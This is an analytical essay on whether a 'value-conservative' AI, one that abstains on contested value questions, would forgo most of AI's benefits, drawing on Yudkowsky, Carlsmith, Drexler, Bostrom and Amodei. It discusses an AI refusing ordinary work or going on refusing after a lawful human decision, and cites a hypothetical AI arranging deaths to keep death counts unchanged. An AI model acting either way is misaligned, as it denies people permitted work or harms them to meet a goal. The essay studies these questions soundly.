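# Does most of the benefit of advanced AI lie where human values agree?

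## The question, and what "contested" can mean

A value-conservative AI is an AI system that abstains or asks people when human values do not clearly settle which available outcome is better. It would go ahead with curing a disease, since almost everyone wants diseases cured. If asked to redesign a country's inheritance law, it would leave the decision to people, since they want different things from such a law even when they know all the relevant facts. Proposals for such AI systems come from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep very capable AI systems from doing serious harm. They are appealing because an AI that acts only where people agree has few chances to force one group's values on everyone else.

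An AI that is cautious about acting on disputed values will leave some good undone, and how much depends on where the benefits of advanced AI lie. Most of the good may need no agreement on those values. The gains in medicine and economic development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes in *Machines of Loving Grace* are possible examples. In that case, a cautious AI can deliver most of the good. But if most of it depends on questions that divide people, the same caution could prevent most of it.

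### Where the idea comes from

An early version appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, written for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue what humankind would want if people knew more and had thought longer. The AI would act where those predicted wishes agree, but where they depend on decisions that humanity has yet to make, it should "leave options open, waiting for our decision." Agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. The AI also needs less consensus to prevent something than to steer the world towards one particular future. When the predictions grow too chaotic, the young AI "does not guess" but leaves the problem pending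 and calls a programmer, or shuts itself down in a controlled way.

About a decade later, Yudkowsky worked out a more modest design on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *Task-directed AGI* contrasts two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with broad abilities like a person's). A "Sovereign" pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. A task-directed AGI carries out limited orders from people and can ask them questions before and during the work. Part of the case for the task-directed design is that explaining to a machine how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects might be simpler than explaining everything that people value. This reasoning already relies on an answer to this report's question, since it assumes that some useful tasks require only a small part of human values.

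Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* adds a way of learning what an order means. Suppose a learner is told that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. Both "all odd numbers" and "all odd numbers between 3 and 19" fit. A conservative learner takes the narrower rule, which excludes numbers quite unlike the examples. Similarly, an AI that has seen five burritos should make a sixth that resembles them closely enough to contain no botulinum toxin, even though nobody showed it a poisoned burrito. It should also prefer familiar methods, such as buying ingredients and cooking them rather than building nanomachines. If an unfamiliar step looks much better, it can flag that step for the user to check. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) lists conservatism among the unsolved problems, and Taylor et al. (2016) put "conservative concepts"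 on MIRI's research agenda.

All this guards against misunderstanding, since the user knows what a burrito is and the machine may not. Much later work addresses the same problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the standard "assistance game", in which a human and a robot share one set of preferences that only the human knows and the robot has to learn. Value-conservatism extends the idea to a harder situation, in which several people know perfectly well what they want but disagree, so questioning any one of them more closely will not help. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) finds that the alignment literature offers limited guidance for cases where human experts remain divided.

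A contested value question is one on which informed people disagree because their values differ, and not only because they lack facts. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, Fred lacks only a fact. He wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so telling him where it is solves the problem. A discovery like that would not settle a dispute over whether a health service should spend a given sum on three more months of life for one old man or on vaccines for a thousand children. Current research on "AI abstention" mostly concerns missing knowledge, as in Fred's case. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), for example, uses the term for models that decline to advise when they are unsure of the answer. In the sense meant here, a model could have a reason to abstain even if it were sure of every fact about the vaccines.

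Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented on Yudkowsky's 2016 list that conservatism leaves an AI at "a significant disadvantage relative to a non-conservative agent". Under the article on task-directed AGI, he objected that an AI which needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision will soon become impractical. He proposed instead an AI that predicts what its user would say and only occasionally asks. Yudkowsky replied that a machine which keeps its side effects small and reports the large ones is probably much easier to build than one with a reliable model of everything people would object to. Their positions are a little closer on contested questions. Good predictions would spare people the many questions with foreseeable answers, but where the correct prediction is that people will disagree, someone still has to decide.

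One reason to accept the disadvantage comes from *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), which asks when a person should let an AI decide on their behalf. If the AI's values differ from the person's, being willing to hand over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, while handing over only some decisions requires less. But the paper also finds that, once an AI's greater reach is taken into account, a capable but misaligned agent can be a better choice than a perfectly aligned one that can do little. Restraint can therefore lose more value than the misalignment it guards against, depending on the size of each loss.

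### When abstaining costs something

A dispute about values does not by itself stand in an AI's way. It matters who has to answer.

Often an AI can do useful work, such as proving a theorem in number theory, without anyone having to settle a contested moral question. In other cases society has to settle one, but the AI does not. Suppose an AI designs a cheaper wind turbine. Some people want turbines on the hills above their town and others want the hills left as they are, so a planning authority will have to choose. The AI's work is finished before that argument begins, and it is equally useful to a town that approves the turbines and one that rejects them.

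Kidney allocation differs from the other two examples because an AI that assigns donor kidneys must act on some view about whether a younger patient goes before one who has waited longer. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how people and language models respond to such dilemmas. People frequently declined to make a definite choice when the considerations were closely balanced. The models did so less often, which could give users more confidence than human judges would express. The study also tried wording the undecided option as "I need more information", because hesitation can come from missing facts as well as from conflicting values. Abstaining also does harm here that it doesn't do in the other two examples, because a donor kidney soon spoils.

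So an AI's abstention causes a loss only where the AI must itself act on an answer, and even then the loss depends on what other people do. If the AI passes the two files to a transplant team that decides within the hour, a patient still gets the kidney, and the abstention has taken an hour of the team's time.

A badly drawn rule can move tasks into the group where caution loses benefits. If an AI refuses to design the turbine because people disagree about where to put it, the town loses the turbine over an argument it could have had without the AI. How much benefit a value-conservative AI forgoes therefore depends on what triggers its caution, and that depends on what people are arguing about.

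### Four disputes about one drug

If an AI could develop a drug against a common cancer, people might disagree about the goal, the means, how the benefits are shared, or the consequences.

Almost everyone would like fewer people to die of cancer, so there is little disagreement about the goal of developing a cancer drug. People disagree more about the means, which might include experiments on primates or on cells from human embryos, or a trial in which half the dying patients receive an older treatment. The AI cannot avoid these disputes, because it has to choose a method to plan the research. It may be able to pick a method that nobody objects to, but the drug would then take longer or cost more to develop.

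Disputes about shares concern who gets the drug and who pays. If the first year's supply covers one patient in ten, some people will want it sold to the highest bidder and others will want it given to the sickest. This dispute can be bitter, but it usually falls to governments, insurers and hospitals, who can debate it while the AI works on the chemistry.

Consequences are whatever follows from success. Arbital's *Low impact* gives the example of curing cancer, which would reduce hospital incomes and increase the world's population. The article describes how an AI told to cure cancer while changing as little else as possible might arrange for other people to die, to keep the yearly death count the same. To rule that out, somebody has to tell the AI which knock-on effects are acceptable, and the line between an acceptable change and a bad one is "value-laden". The article's fallback is for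 people to approve a short list of expected effects in advance and have the AI report any other large ones to its operators.

How much benefit is lost when an AI avoids contested work depends mostly on whether disputes about consequences count. Every large benefit changes something that somebody would have preferred to keep, such as a hospital's income or a country's age structure. If an AI abstains whenever informed people disagree about any later effect of its work, then a cancer drug is contested, and so is cheap electricity, and hardly any large benefit is left for it to pursue. If it abstains only when they disagree about the goal or the means, it can still work on most of medicine. Two people can agree entirely about what humans value and still give very different estimates of the benefit lost, merely because they have different rules for abstaining in mind.

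### What counts as getting the benefits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a standard for judging whether a safety strategy has given up too much. A strategy should avoid losing control of AI and also gain "access to the main benefits" of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human experts at practically every cognitive task. The benefits are whatever good things such AIs could do "if they tried, and if you let them." In earlier notes under the same title, he lists radical abundance, an end to disease, very advanced technology and superintelligent advice. The word "main" allows trade-offs, such as some delay or AI that runs 10% slower.

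Carlsmith's "access" condition requires only that some humans be able to realise the benefits if they choose to, not that they do. If people could have used AI to cure cancer and decided against it, the condition would still be met. Two AIs that could both be called value-conservative can therefore differ greatly in how much access they preserve. An AI that returns contested choices to people and then does as they decide gives up rather little, while one that keeps refusing for as long as anyone objects, even after a lawful decision, takes the access away.

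Carlsmith puts special weight on "transition benefits", the help that AI could give in managing the arrival of still more advanced AI. He includes help with wise decisions that involve difficult ethical and philosophical questions. These questions are contested almost by definition, so an AI that abstains on contested questions could limit this benefit. It could still provide much of this help by setting out the arguments and leaving the verdict to people, but not by staying silent on the whole subject.

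### Putting the pieces into a formula

For the actual outcome, as opposed to access, simple arithmetic helps. Divide the possible benefits into domains, numbered *i*. Domain *i* has value $v_i$, of which a share $c_i$ turns on a contested question that the AI would have to answer itself. People recover a share $r_i$ of that contested part by making the decision themselves. The share of all benefit that is lost is then

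$$F = \frac{\sum_i v_i\, c_i\,(1 - r_i)}{\sum_i v_i}$$

The numbers below are invented to show how the formula works and estimate nothing.

| Domain | Value *v* | Contested share *c* | Lost if *r* = 0 | Lost if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.2 | 12 | 6 |
| B | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 33 | 16.5 |

If nobody steps in, the abstaining AI forgoes 33% of the benefit. If people settle half of what it leaves open, the loss falls to 16.5%. Domain C is almost wholly contested but accounts for the smallest part of the loss, because it holds little value. If its value were 1,000 instead of 10, the loss with *r* at zero would rise to about 85%. Philosophers who think that truly great futures are a narrow target are in effect arguing for a value like 1,000. Recovery can also vary across domains. If existing institutions handle 90% of the contested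 matters in A and B and none in C, the loss is 11.4% with the original numbers, and most of it comes from C.

The formula makes three simplifications. It puts cures and, say, the fair division of wealth on one scale, and people who disagree about values will also disagree about that scale. It treats the domains as separate, though research abandoned in one might have led to discoveries in another. It also assumes that the AI would have done good by acting on the contested part. Acting on a bad answer could do harm instead, so *F* is the loss before subtracting any harm that the caution prevented.

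It also ignores time. Value is forgone if the AI abstains and nobody else ever decides, but only postponed if someone decides later. When Yudkowsky's young AI leaves a problem pending, it postpones the benefit, which is forgone only if the problem is never settled. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use a similar distinction in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue against rushing to build superintelligence and call "now or never" a false dichotomy, since people could take the time to do it properly and still have the benefits. They also mention the objection that people are dying of cancer, heart disease and old age in the meantime. Someone who dies the year before a cure is approved loses its benefit entirely, even though the cure was only postponed.

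How much an open question delays a benefit depends on what else is delaying it. In *the costs of caution*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that designing the Covid vaccine took very little time, while human trials, manufacturing and distribution took far longer. Another replied that such bottlenecks are compatible with AI advancing medicine by the equivalent of a century. Both can be right, and if trials do remain slow, people can debate open questions while they run. For example, if a government needs two years to decide who pays for a cancer drug, it delays nobody's treatment by starting at the same time as a four-year trial, but patients wait two years longer if it starts only after the results.

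## The case that health and plenty serve almost every set of values

Some things are useful for almost any purpose. A monk and a stockbroker want very different lives, but tuberculosis would get in the way of both, and both are better off with cheap electricity. If the largest benefits of advanced AI are also useful to almost everyone, an AI can deliver most of those benefits while staying out of disputes about values.

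The argument is that health, income and knowledge help people with nearly any aim, and that many things people want take only a limited amount of resources, after which more adds little. A large enough increase in resources could therefore leave almost everyone better off by their own standards, even if they never agree on whose standards are right. On this view, very capable AI could bring the whole world something close to what economists call a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off.

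### Goods for any purpose

The idea that some goods suit every plan of life comes from political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing how rich or talented they are, which religion they follow, or even what they value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, Rawls gave these people a reason to prefer one society to another by supposing that they want "primary goods", which are useful in a wide variety of lives. His list has basic freedoms, a real chance to reach positions of authority, money, and the "social bases of self-respect", meaning the features of a society's institutions that let people feel that others respect them and that their plans are worth pursuing. He also counted health as a primary good, but called it a natural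 one because society can influence it but can't directly distribute it.

An AI that does not know which human values are correct can still tell that a malaria vaccine would help, because hardly any plan of life goes better with malaria.

Rawls's critics doubted that his list was as neutral as he thought. Adina Schwartz pointed out that someone who stepped out from behind the veil and found that she was a socialist might reject a society built on the preference for more wealth. Thomas Nagel thought that primary goods favoured individualistic lives over ones that depend on ties between people. These objections weaken the case for wealth more than the case for health. Amartya Sen's criticism even strengthens the case for medicine. He argued that the same income does less for a disabled person than for others, which is a reason to care about what people can do as well as what they own.

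### Wants that have a limit

A satiable value, such as having enough to eat, is one that a limited amount of resources can satisfy almost fully. The economist Alex Imas notes in *What will be scarce?* that about 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today. Americans eat more than they did then, but a person can only eat so much, so food's share of their income shrank as they grew richer.

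Most people's desire for money may have a limit. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries a majority chose $10 million or less, and in a few a majority chose $1 million or less. But 8% to 39% of people, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get. These people tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power and success. A country's level of economic development did not explain the difference.

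The answers are hypothetical, and people who say they want $10 million might want $20 million once they had it. The minority who want unlimited wealth also matter more than their number suggests, because they probably try harder than others to get it.

### Two actors and a thousandfold gain

The engineer Eric Drexler used a small model in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) to argue that great abundance could make fighting over resources pointless. An article with the same title describes the model more fully. Two actors, who could be people, companies or countries, each start with half of one unit of resources. While the total stays fixed, any gain for one is a loss for the other. Then the total grows and they have to divide it.

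Drexler measures the value of a holding by its logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same. An actor that ends up with a share *s* of a total that has grown *G*-fold gains

$$\Delta U = \ln\left(\frac{sG}{0.5}\right)$$

With natural logarithms, this gives the following gains.

| Growth in the total | Equal split | 90% share | 10% share | Advantage of 90% over an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
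| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 0.59 |
| 1,000-fold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 0.59 |

Suppose two actors each hold half of all resources. If the total grows by half, taking 90% of it gives one actor more than twice the gain it would get from an even split and leaves the other worse off than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, even an actor left with a tenth has 200 times what it started with.

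Taking 90% instead of half is worth an extra 0.59 in both the richer and the poorer world, because the difference depends only on the ratio between the two shares. The argument therefore has to rest on how large the shared gain is by comparison. The extra 0.59 is almost one and a half times the gain from an equal split when resources grow by half, but less than 9% of it when they grow a thousandfold.

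The comparison matters because an attempt to take nearly everything can fail. Drexler argues that such an attempt provokes a conflict that a fairer offer would have avoided. Suppose an attempt to take 90% either succeeds or starts a fight that destroys all the growth, leaving both actors where they began. With 1.5-fold growth, the attempt is worthwhile on average if its chance of success is more than 41%. With thousandfold growth, the chance must exceed 92%.

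But suppose instead that the loser of the fight ends up with the 10% share. The attempt is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above 73%, at either rate of growth. So in this model abundance discourages a grab only if a failed grab puts the abundance at risk. That seems plausible for nuclear powers, and less so for a company that tries to outmanoeuvre its rivals in court.

The article notes in a footnote that the logarithm has a weakness. It counts a rise from $100,000 to $200,000 a year as equal to a rise from $100 million to $200 million, yet most people would much rather double their present income than double an enormous windfall. How much a gain seems to be worth depends on how much people have when they consider it. This partly helps Drexler, because from today's position the difference between a huge fortune and a slightly larger one may feel like even less than 0.59. But he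 also has to assume that the actors face the whole expansion as a single decision. If growth comes in steps of 50%, a thousandfold increase takes about seventeen steps, and at each one the actors face the temptation that the model shows for 1.5-fold growth. At 3.5% a year, the article's figure for typical world growth, a thousandfold increase would take about 200 years.

The model also gives a very different result for an actor who values every extra unit as much as the last, as some moral views do. For such an actor, taking 90% instead of half is worth 0.6 units after 1.5-fold growth and 400 units after thousandfold growth, so abundance increases the gain from taking the larger share.

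For the typical actor in Drexler's model, though, the dispute over shares affects only a small part of the possible gain when growth is large. Getting 90% instead of an equal split accounts for 59% of the greedier actor's possible gain when resources grow by half, but only 8% when they grow a thousandfold. A value-conservative AI could let people decide the split and still deliver the rest of the gain. This works only if the AI can start on the growth before the split is settled. If each side refuses to begin until it knows its share, the dispute can delay the rest of the gain as well.

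### What a little goodwill could buy

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) reach a similar conclusion in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* without assuming a particular utility function. They ask how the prospect of superintelligence should shift the priorities of people with many different political outlooks, without choosing among those outlooks. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. Someone who cares a great deal about equality and someone who cares little about it start from different places, but the same new circumstances may give both a reason to move in the same direction.

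One such circumstance is extreme wealth. If the economy grew until 5% of world output could pay everyone $40,000 a year and provide excellent healthcare, the case for doing so would be stronger than the case for a basic income today, which would cost a larger share of output and give people less. Similarly, whether a state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid or nothing makes little difference if the state is poor, but an enormous difference if it is so rich that 0.1% could give everyone on Earth an excellent life.

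Their third example is factory farming. A planner who cares mostly about what consumers want, and very slightly about animals, may allow factory farms in a poor society because they make meat cheaper. As the society grows richer, the planner eventually discourages them. In a rich enough society, it hardly matters how much the planner cares about animals, as long as the planner cares a little. Bostrom and his colleagues call the general aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. More generosity would be welcome, but it matters most that there is some.

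They attach a condition that limits how many disputes wealth can settle. The neglected value must compete with stronger ones only for resources and must not face direct opposition. A national park and a hospital can compete for the same money, and a rich enough society can have both. If two religions each want sole possession of the same hilltop, no amount of money can satisfy both. Rawls thought justice becomes necessary partly because resources are moderately scarce and partly because people hold different religious and philosophical convictions, and plenty removes only the scarcity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, history suggests that commitments to other people and to doctrines cause conflict at least as often as self-interest does.

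Technology may still remove some of the direct conflicts. Bostrom and colleagues expect that good enough meat substitutes would let people enjoy their dinner without harming animals, so the planner would not have to trade one off against the other.

Paying everyone $40,000 a year out of 5% of output would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. The economist Robin Hanson expects doublings every year or even every month once machines match human minds. Meeting the wants that people reported to Bain and Bongiorno would cost more. Ten million dollars each for 7.6 billion people comes to $76 quadrillion, or more than 900 years of world output at the 2017 level. Covering that from a single year's output would take roughly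 Drexler's thousandfold growth.

Plenty also depends on how many people share it. Bostrom and colleagues warn that if digital minds come to count as people, their numbers could grow so fast that average income falls towards bare subsistence unless somebody limits who may create new ones. Such a limit would be extremely contested, and the benefits of abundance might depend on it.

### How far shared intuitions reach

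Amodei ends *Machines of Loving Grace* with a moral version of the argument. He writes that "basic human intuitions of fairness, cooperation, curiosity, and autonomy are hard to argue with", which is a weaker claim than saying everyone shares them. He thinks it is easy to persuade people that children should not die of a preventable disease, and easy from there to argue that everyone's children deserve the same protection. He believes such intuitions, if followed far enough, lead to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values.

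Amodei's vision loses support when it turns to politics. Almost nobody defends letting children die of measles, but plenty of governments, and some of their citizens, reject democracy. Amodei admits that his vision "embodies values and political choices that not everyone will agree with." He also sees no strong reason to expect AI to advance peace and democracy as he expects it to advance health and reduce poverty, and he thinks people will have to fight for them. His essay therefore supports the claim that people agree on medicine and economic development much more strongly than the claim that they agree on political reform.

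### Goods that only some people can have

Rawls's choosers feel no envy and care only about how much they have, but real people also compare themselves with others. The worth of a positional good, such as status, depends on having more of it than others, and no amount of growth can put everyone above average. Imas argues that comparative wants are hard to satisfy and become more important as people meet their other needs. In an experiment he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they knew that some randomly chosen people could not have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they could not have been trying to impress anyone.

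Drexler replies that growth can leave everyone's rank unchanged. In his deliberately extravagant example, billionaires build starships and the poorest people on Earth have only orbital spacecraft. But even people who lose rank might come out ahead. Suppose each actor in his model also cares, again logarithmically, about the ratio between its holding and the other's, with a weight *k* (a weight of 1 means it cares as much about the ratio as about the holding itself). After thousandfold growth, the actor with a 10% share gains 5.30 from its resources and loses 2.20 × *k* from falling to a ninth of its rival's holding. It ends up worse off only if *k* is above about 2.4. People who care that much about rank surely exist, but they would have to be common to undermine the argument.

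People can also seek status in more than one hierarchy, so a mediocre lawyer can be the best chess player in town. *Polycentric status contests* (2026), an economics journal article, uses a theoretical model to predict that markets tend to split the worst status contests into competing hierarchies. Imas's experiment gives some reason to doubt that this helps, since a person who wants what others cannot have will probably still want it in the new hierarchy.

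Status matters less than it may seem when working out what we lose by making AI cautious. If one person can gain status only when another loses it, no AI can increase the total, so a value-conservative AI gives up nothing by staying out of the contest.

### Power over other people

Drexler thinks power is harder to deal with than wealth. He argues that people object when others have vast resources because those resources tend to be used against them, and he calls the wish for power over others "problematic" even under abundance. One person can gain control over another only at the other's expense. In Bain and Bongiorno's survey, the minority who wanted unlimited money were also more inclined to value power.

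Advanced AI might make this worse. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways it could concentrate wealth and power. Income could move from workers to the owners of machines, who are far fewer. Whoever builds superintelligence first might gain a decisive lead. Automated police and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without support from the public or even the wider elite. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI will make existing powers more effective and more entrenched, leaving less potential for social change. Amodei, more worried in his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls it "deeply unclear" whether our institutions are mature enough for the power that AI will bring.

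The best reply is that most people do not want much power. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that nearly everyone would prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten people and a 90% chance of controlling nobody. Since nobody yet knows who will build the most advanced AI, most parties would benefit from agreeing in advance to guarantee everyone a share of wealth and power, much as homeowners buy insurance before they know whose house will burn. Drexler adds that good defensive technology could keep weaker actors safe from richer ones, but he does not show how and says the idea needs more study.

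I doubt that a bargain that suits typical people would restrain an unusual one. The person best placed to break it may be one of the few who would take the 10% chance. A value-conservative AI could refuse to help, since few actions are more contested than seizing power, but its refusal would not stop anyone else's AI from helping.

### Work

Rawls believed that people enjoy using skills they have trained, and enjoy them more as the activity becomes more demanding. Someone who is good at both games usually prefers chess to checkers. He called this the Aristotelian principle and linked the use of such abilities to self-respect, which he also counted among the all-purpose "primary goods". If AI systems do most of the work, people could gain income but lose a source of respect. Growth would then increase one all-purpose good at the expense of another, and people would disagree about whether this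 was worth it.

Amodei replies that most people are not the best in the world at anything and do not seem to mind. People enjoy swimming and video games that produce no economic value, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships. Hunter-gatherers might have thought a life without hunting was pointless, and they would have been wrong about us. This is persuasive about enjoyment but less so about being needed, because nobody depends on someone else's swimming the way patients depend on a nurse.

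Amodei finds the economic question harder than the question of meaning. He expects AI to eventually become so cheap and capable that the present economic system no longer makes sense. A universal basic income might be part of the answer, but he thinks society will need a broader conversation about how to organise the economy. That conversation would be a dispute about who gets what share of the wealth, and a value-conservative AI could inform it but not settle it.

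Imas offers a different reply, that people will keep paying for human work because a human does it. In one of his experiments, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a person, but only 21% to one made with AI. He expects richer consumers to spend more on teaching, care, hospitality and craft, where the person is part of what they are buying. In research he cites, rising incomes account for over 75% of past shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. Bids for art prints are thin evidence about a whole economy, and Imas concedes that labour's share of income may fall and that poor countries that depend on commodity exports may fare worse. But if he is right, the wish to have what others cannot, which makes the desire for status so hard to satisfy, would also keep many people in work.

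### Poverty in a rich world

The world already grows enough food for everyone and has cures for many of the diseases that kill poor people. Another objection is that poor people go without both because they lack money and influence, so the people who control today's technology will also control advanced AI.

History gives a partial answer. Better fertilisers, pesticides and machinery greatly increased crop yields in the twentieth century, and Amodei credits them with saving millions of people from hunger. These gains did not require a fairer distribution of power. He also points out that mobile phones began as a luxury and became cheap within a few years. When help becomes cheap enough, people who care only slightly about the poor may be willing to pay for it, like the rich state that gives away 0.1% of its income.

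This reply works if the cost of help is what keeps people poor. It fails if those who control the resources do not care at all. It also fails if they benefit from other people's poverty, because that breaks the condition that nobody directly opposes the neglected value. For example, a landlord who relies on desperate tenants will not welcome an end to their desperation, however little it costs.

The objection also changes the estimate of how much benefit an AI gives up by being cautious. If poverty is mostly a shortage of cheap goods, an AI can do a great deal about it without taking sides. But the more poverty depends on power, the more contested the work of ending it becomes, and the more of that work a value-conservative AI has to leave to people. It could design a cheap drug for a disease of the poor, but it would have no mandate to act if a government kept the drug from them.

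## Where curing disease turns into enhancement and longer life

A malaria drug is an easy case for a value-conservative AI. But medicine can also enhance healthy people or delay old age, and not everyone wants that. Enhancement means raising a human capacity above what counts as normal health. An AI that stays out of disputes seems to need a line between treating illness and enhancement, but people disagree about where that line is and whether it exists.

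### Seven predictions about health

We can test this on Amodei's list of medical advances. He expects AI to pack 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. A few discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and he thinks they could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The table sorts the seven results he predicts for physical health by what people might dispute, and its entries are rough judgements.

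| Predicted result | Goal | Means | Shares | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all natural infectious disease prevented or treated | Agreed | Compulsory vaccination | Who pays in poor countries | Few |
| Most cancer eliminated | Agreed | Animal tests, trials | Price of tailored treatments | Few |
| Genetic disease prevented or cured | Mostly agreed | Embryo screening | Access to screening | Fewer people born with some conditions |
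| Alzheimer's prevented | Agreed | Treating people without symptoms | Cost of treating so many | Few |
| Better treatment of diabetes, obesity, heart disease and others | Mostly agreed | Few disputes | Price of drugs | Few |
| "Biological freedom" | Disputed | Altering healthy bodies | Who can afford it | Pressure to keep up |
| Lifespan doubled to about 150 | Disputed | Long trials on healthy people | Who gets it first | Pensions, jobs, population, power |

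People broadly agree on the goal in the first five rows but not in the last two. Serious disputes about means begin earlier, with genetic disease. Amodei expects better embryo screening to prevent most of it, and a safer successor to CRISPR to cure most of it in people already alive. Screening prevents disease by letting parents choose which embryo to implant, and people who believe an embryo has the moral standing of a child reject it. An AI could avoid the dispute by working only on gene editing, but Amodei thinks illnesses that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to be cured, so families with those illnesses would go without the better screening the AI could have developed.

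Preventing Alzheimer's raises a different problem, because treatment has to begin before symptoms, in people who feel well. *On the reconceptualization of Alzheimer’s disease* compares two philosophers whose theories bear on whether such people are already ill. Lennart Nordenfelt ties health to a person's ability to reach their vital goals, which early changes in the brain may not yet affect. For Christopher Boorse, it matters only whether some part of the body is working abnormally. Patients probably won't care who is right, since people can disagree about the word "disease" and still want the same treatment. Medicine already treats high blood pressure as a disease in people without symptoms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* points out.

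Amodei uses "biological freedom" to mean that people would fully control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes. Some of this control is decades old. Millions of women take the contraceptive pill, which treats no disease, so people already accept some uses of medicine beyond treating disease. When adults choose only for themselves, people who want different bodies can each have what they want without agreeing on whose taste is better. This is no longer true when people choose for someone else, as when parents pick a child's traits, or when they want a positional good such as being tall, which depends on how they compare with others.

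The last item, a doubling of the human lifespan, is the most disputed. Amodei notes that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so another doubling would be "on trend". He concedes that slowing ageing is biologically different from preventing the childhood deaths behind much of the earlier gain. People would also be accepting something less familiar, since healthy 75-year-olds were already well known in 1900 and nobody has met a 150-year-old.

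Amodei's predictions for the mind also move from curing disease to enhancement. Few people would object to curing depression or schizophrenia. But he also hopes to help people who anger easily or have trouble focusing, and to make moments of inspiration and "meditative peace" a larger part of ordinary life. He expects embryo screening for complex traits to be controversial, though he guesses that most people would support it for severe mental illness. Curing psychopathy would greatly benefit other people, but psychopaths may not think they need a cure.

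### Two accounts of disease

People mostly agree on Amodei's goals when he names diseases to cure, but agree less when he names capacities to enhance. An AI could use that pattern to judge where people agree if it had a reliable definition of disease.

Boorse tried to supply one that rests on biology alone. *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* sets out his definitions. He compares each person with a reference class, meaning people of the same age group and sex. A body part's normal function is its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction in that class. A disease is an internal state that pushes some function below its typical efficiency. In symbols, a part is diseased when

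$$x < \mu_g - d$$

where *x* is how well the part works in this person, $\mu_g$ is the average for reference class *g*, and *d* is the shortfall that still counts as normal. Boorse accepts that the size of *d* is a convention. Treatment then brings *x* back into the normal range, and enhancement lifts it above that range.

Boorse's account of disease would suit a value-conservative AI, which could measure how well hearts and kidneys work without asking anyone what they value. But people may not care about the line it draws between disease and health. Suppose two boys will both grow up to be very short, one because his body makes too little growth hormone and the other because his parents are short. On Boorse's account, only the first has a disease. If an injection would add the same height to both, the second boy may reasonably ask why that difference matters.

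Other philosophers and social scientists think that deciding what counts as a disease involves value judgments from the start. On their view, often called constructivism, a disease is a harm that people blame on some bodily process, and science can't identify malfunctions without a prior idea of how people ought to be. Some past diagnoses support this view. In the nineteenth century, the American doctor Samuel Cartwright diagnosed slaves who ran away with a disease he called "drapetomania". Psychiatrists once classified homosexuality as an illness, and dropped the diagnosis after activists argued against it on moral grounds.

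People can be badly off without being ill, which is a difficulty for constructivists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of being poor and having no sense of humour. The British philosopher John Harris proposed an emergency-room test, under which a condition is a disorder if it makes someone worse off and hospital staff would be negligent not to remedy it when they could. Taken literally, the test would require hospital staff to teach immigrants the local language.

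A popular compromise definition of disease, which Jerome Wakefield developed for mental disorders, requires both a malfunction and a harm. It fits most ordinary cases, but an AI using it would have to judge both, and people can disagree about the harm even when they agree about the malfunction.

### Is ageing a disease?

All these accounts count tuberculosis as a disease, but they disagree about ageing. Even philosophers who want a purely factual answer reach opposite conclusions. *Why We Should Not Characterize Aging as a Disease* (Al-Juhany, 2025) describes their positions. Boorse accepts that ageing brings real dysfunctions, but he does not count ageing itself as a disease because those dysfunctions are typical of old people. Gunnar De Winter compares old people with adults of all ages and concludes that ageing is a disease.

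Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organ scores 60 on average at age 80 and 88 across all adults, and that the permitted shortfall *d* is 20. An 80-year-old woman who scores 60 is above the limit of 40 for her age but below the limit of 68 for all adults. Her organ is therefore healthy by Boorse's definition and diseased by De Winter's.

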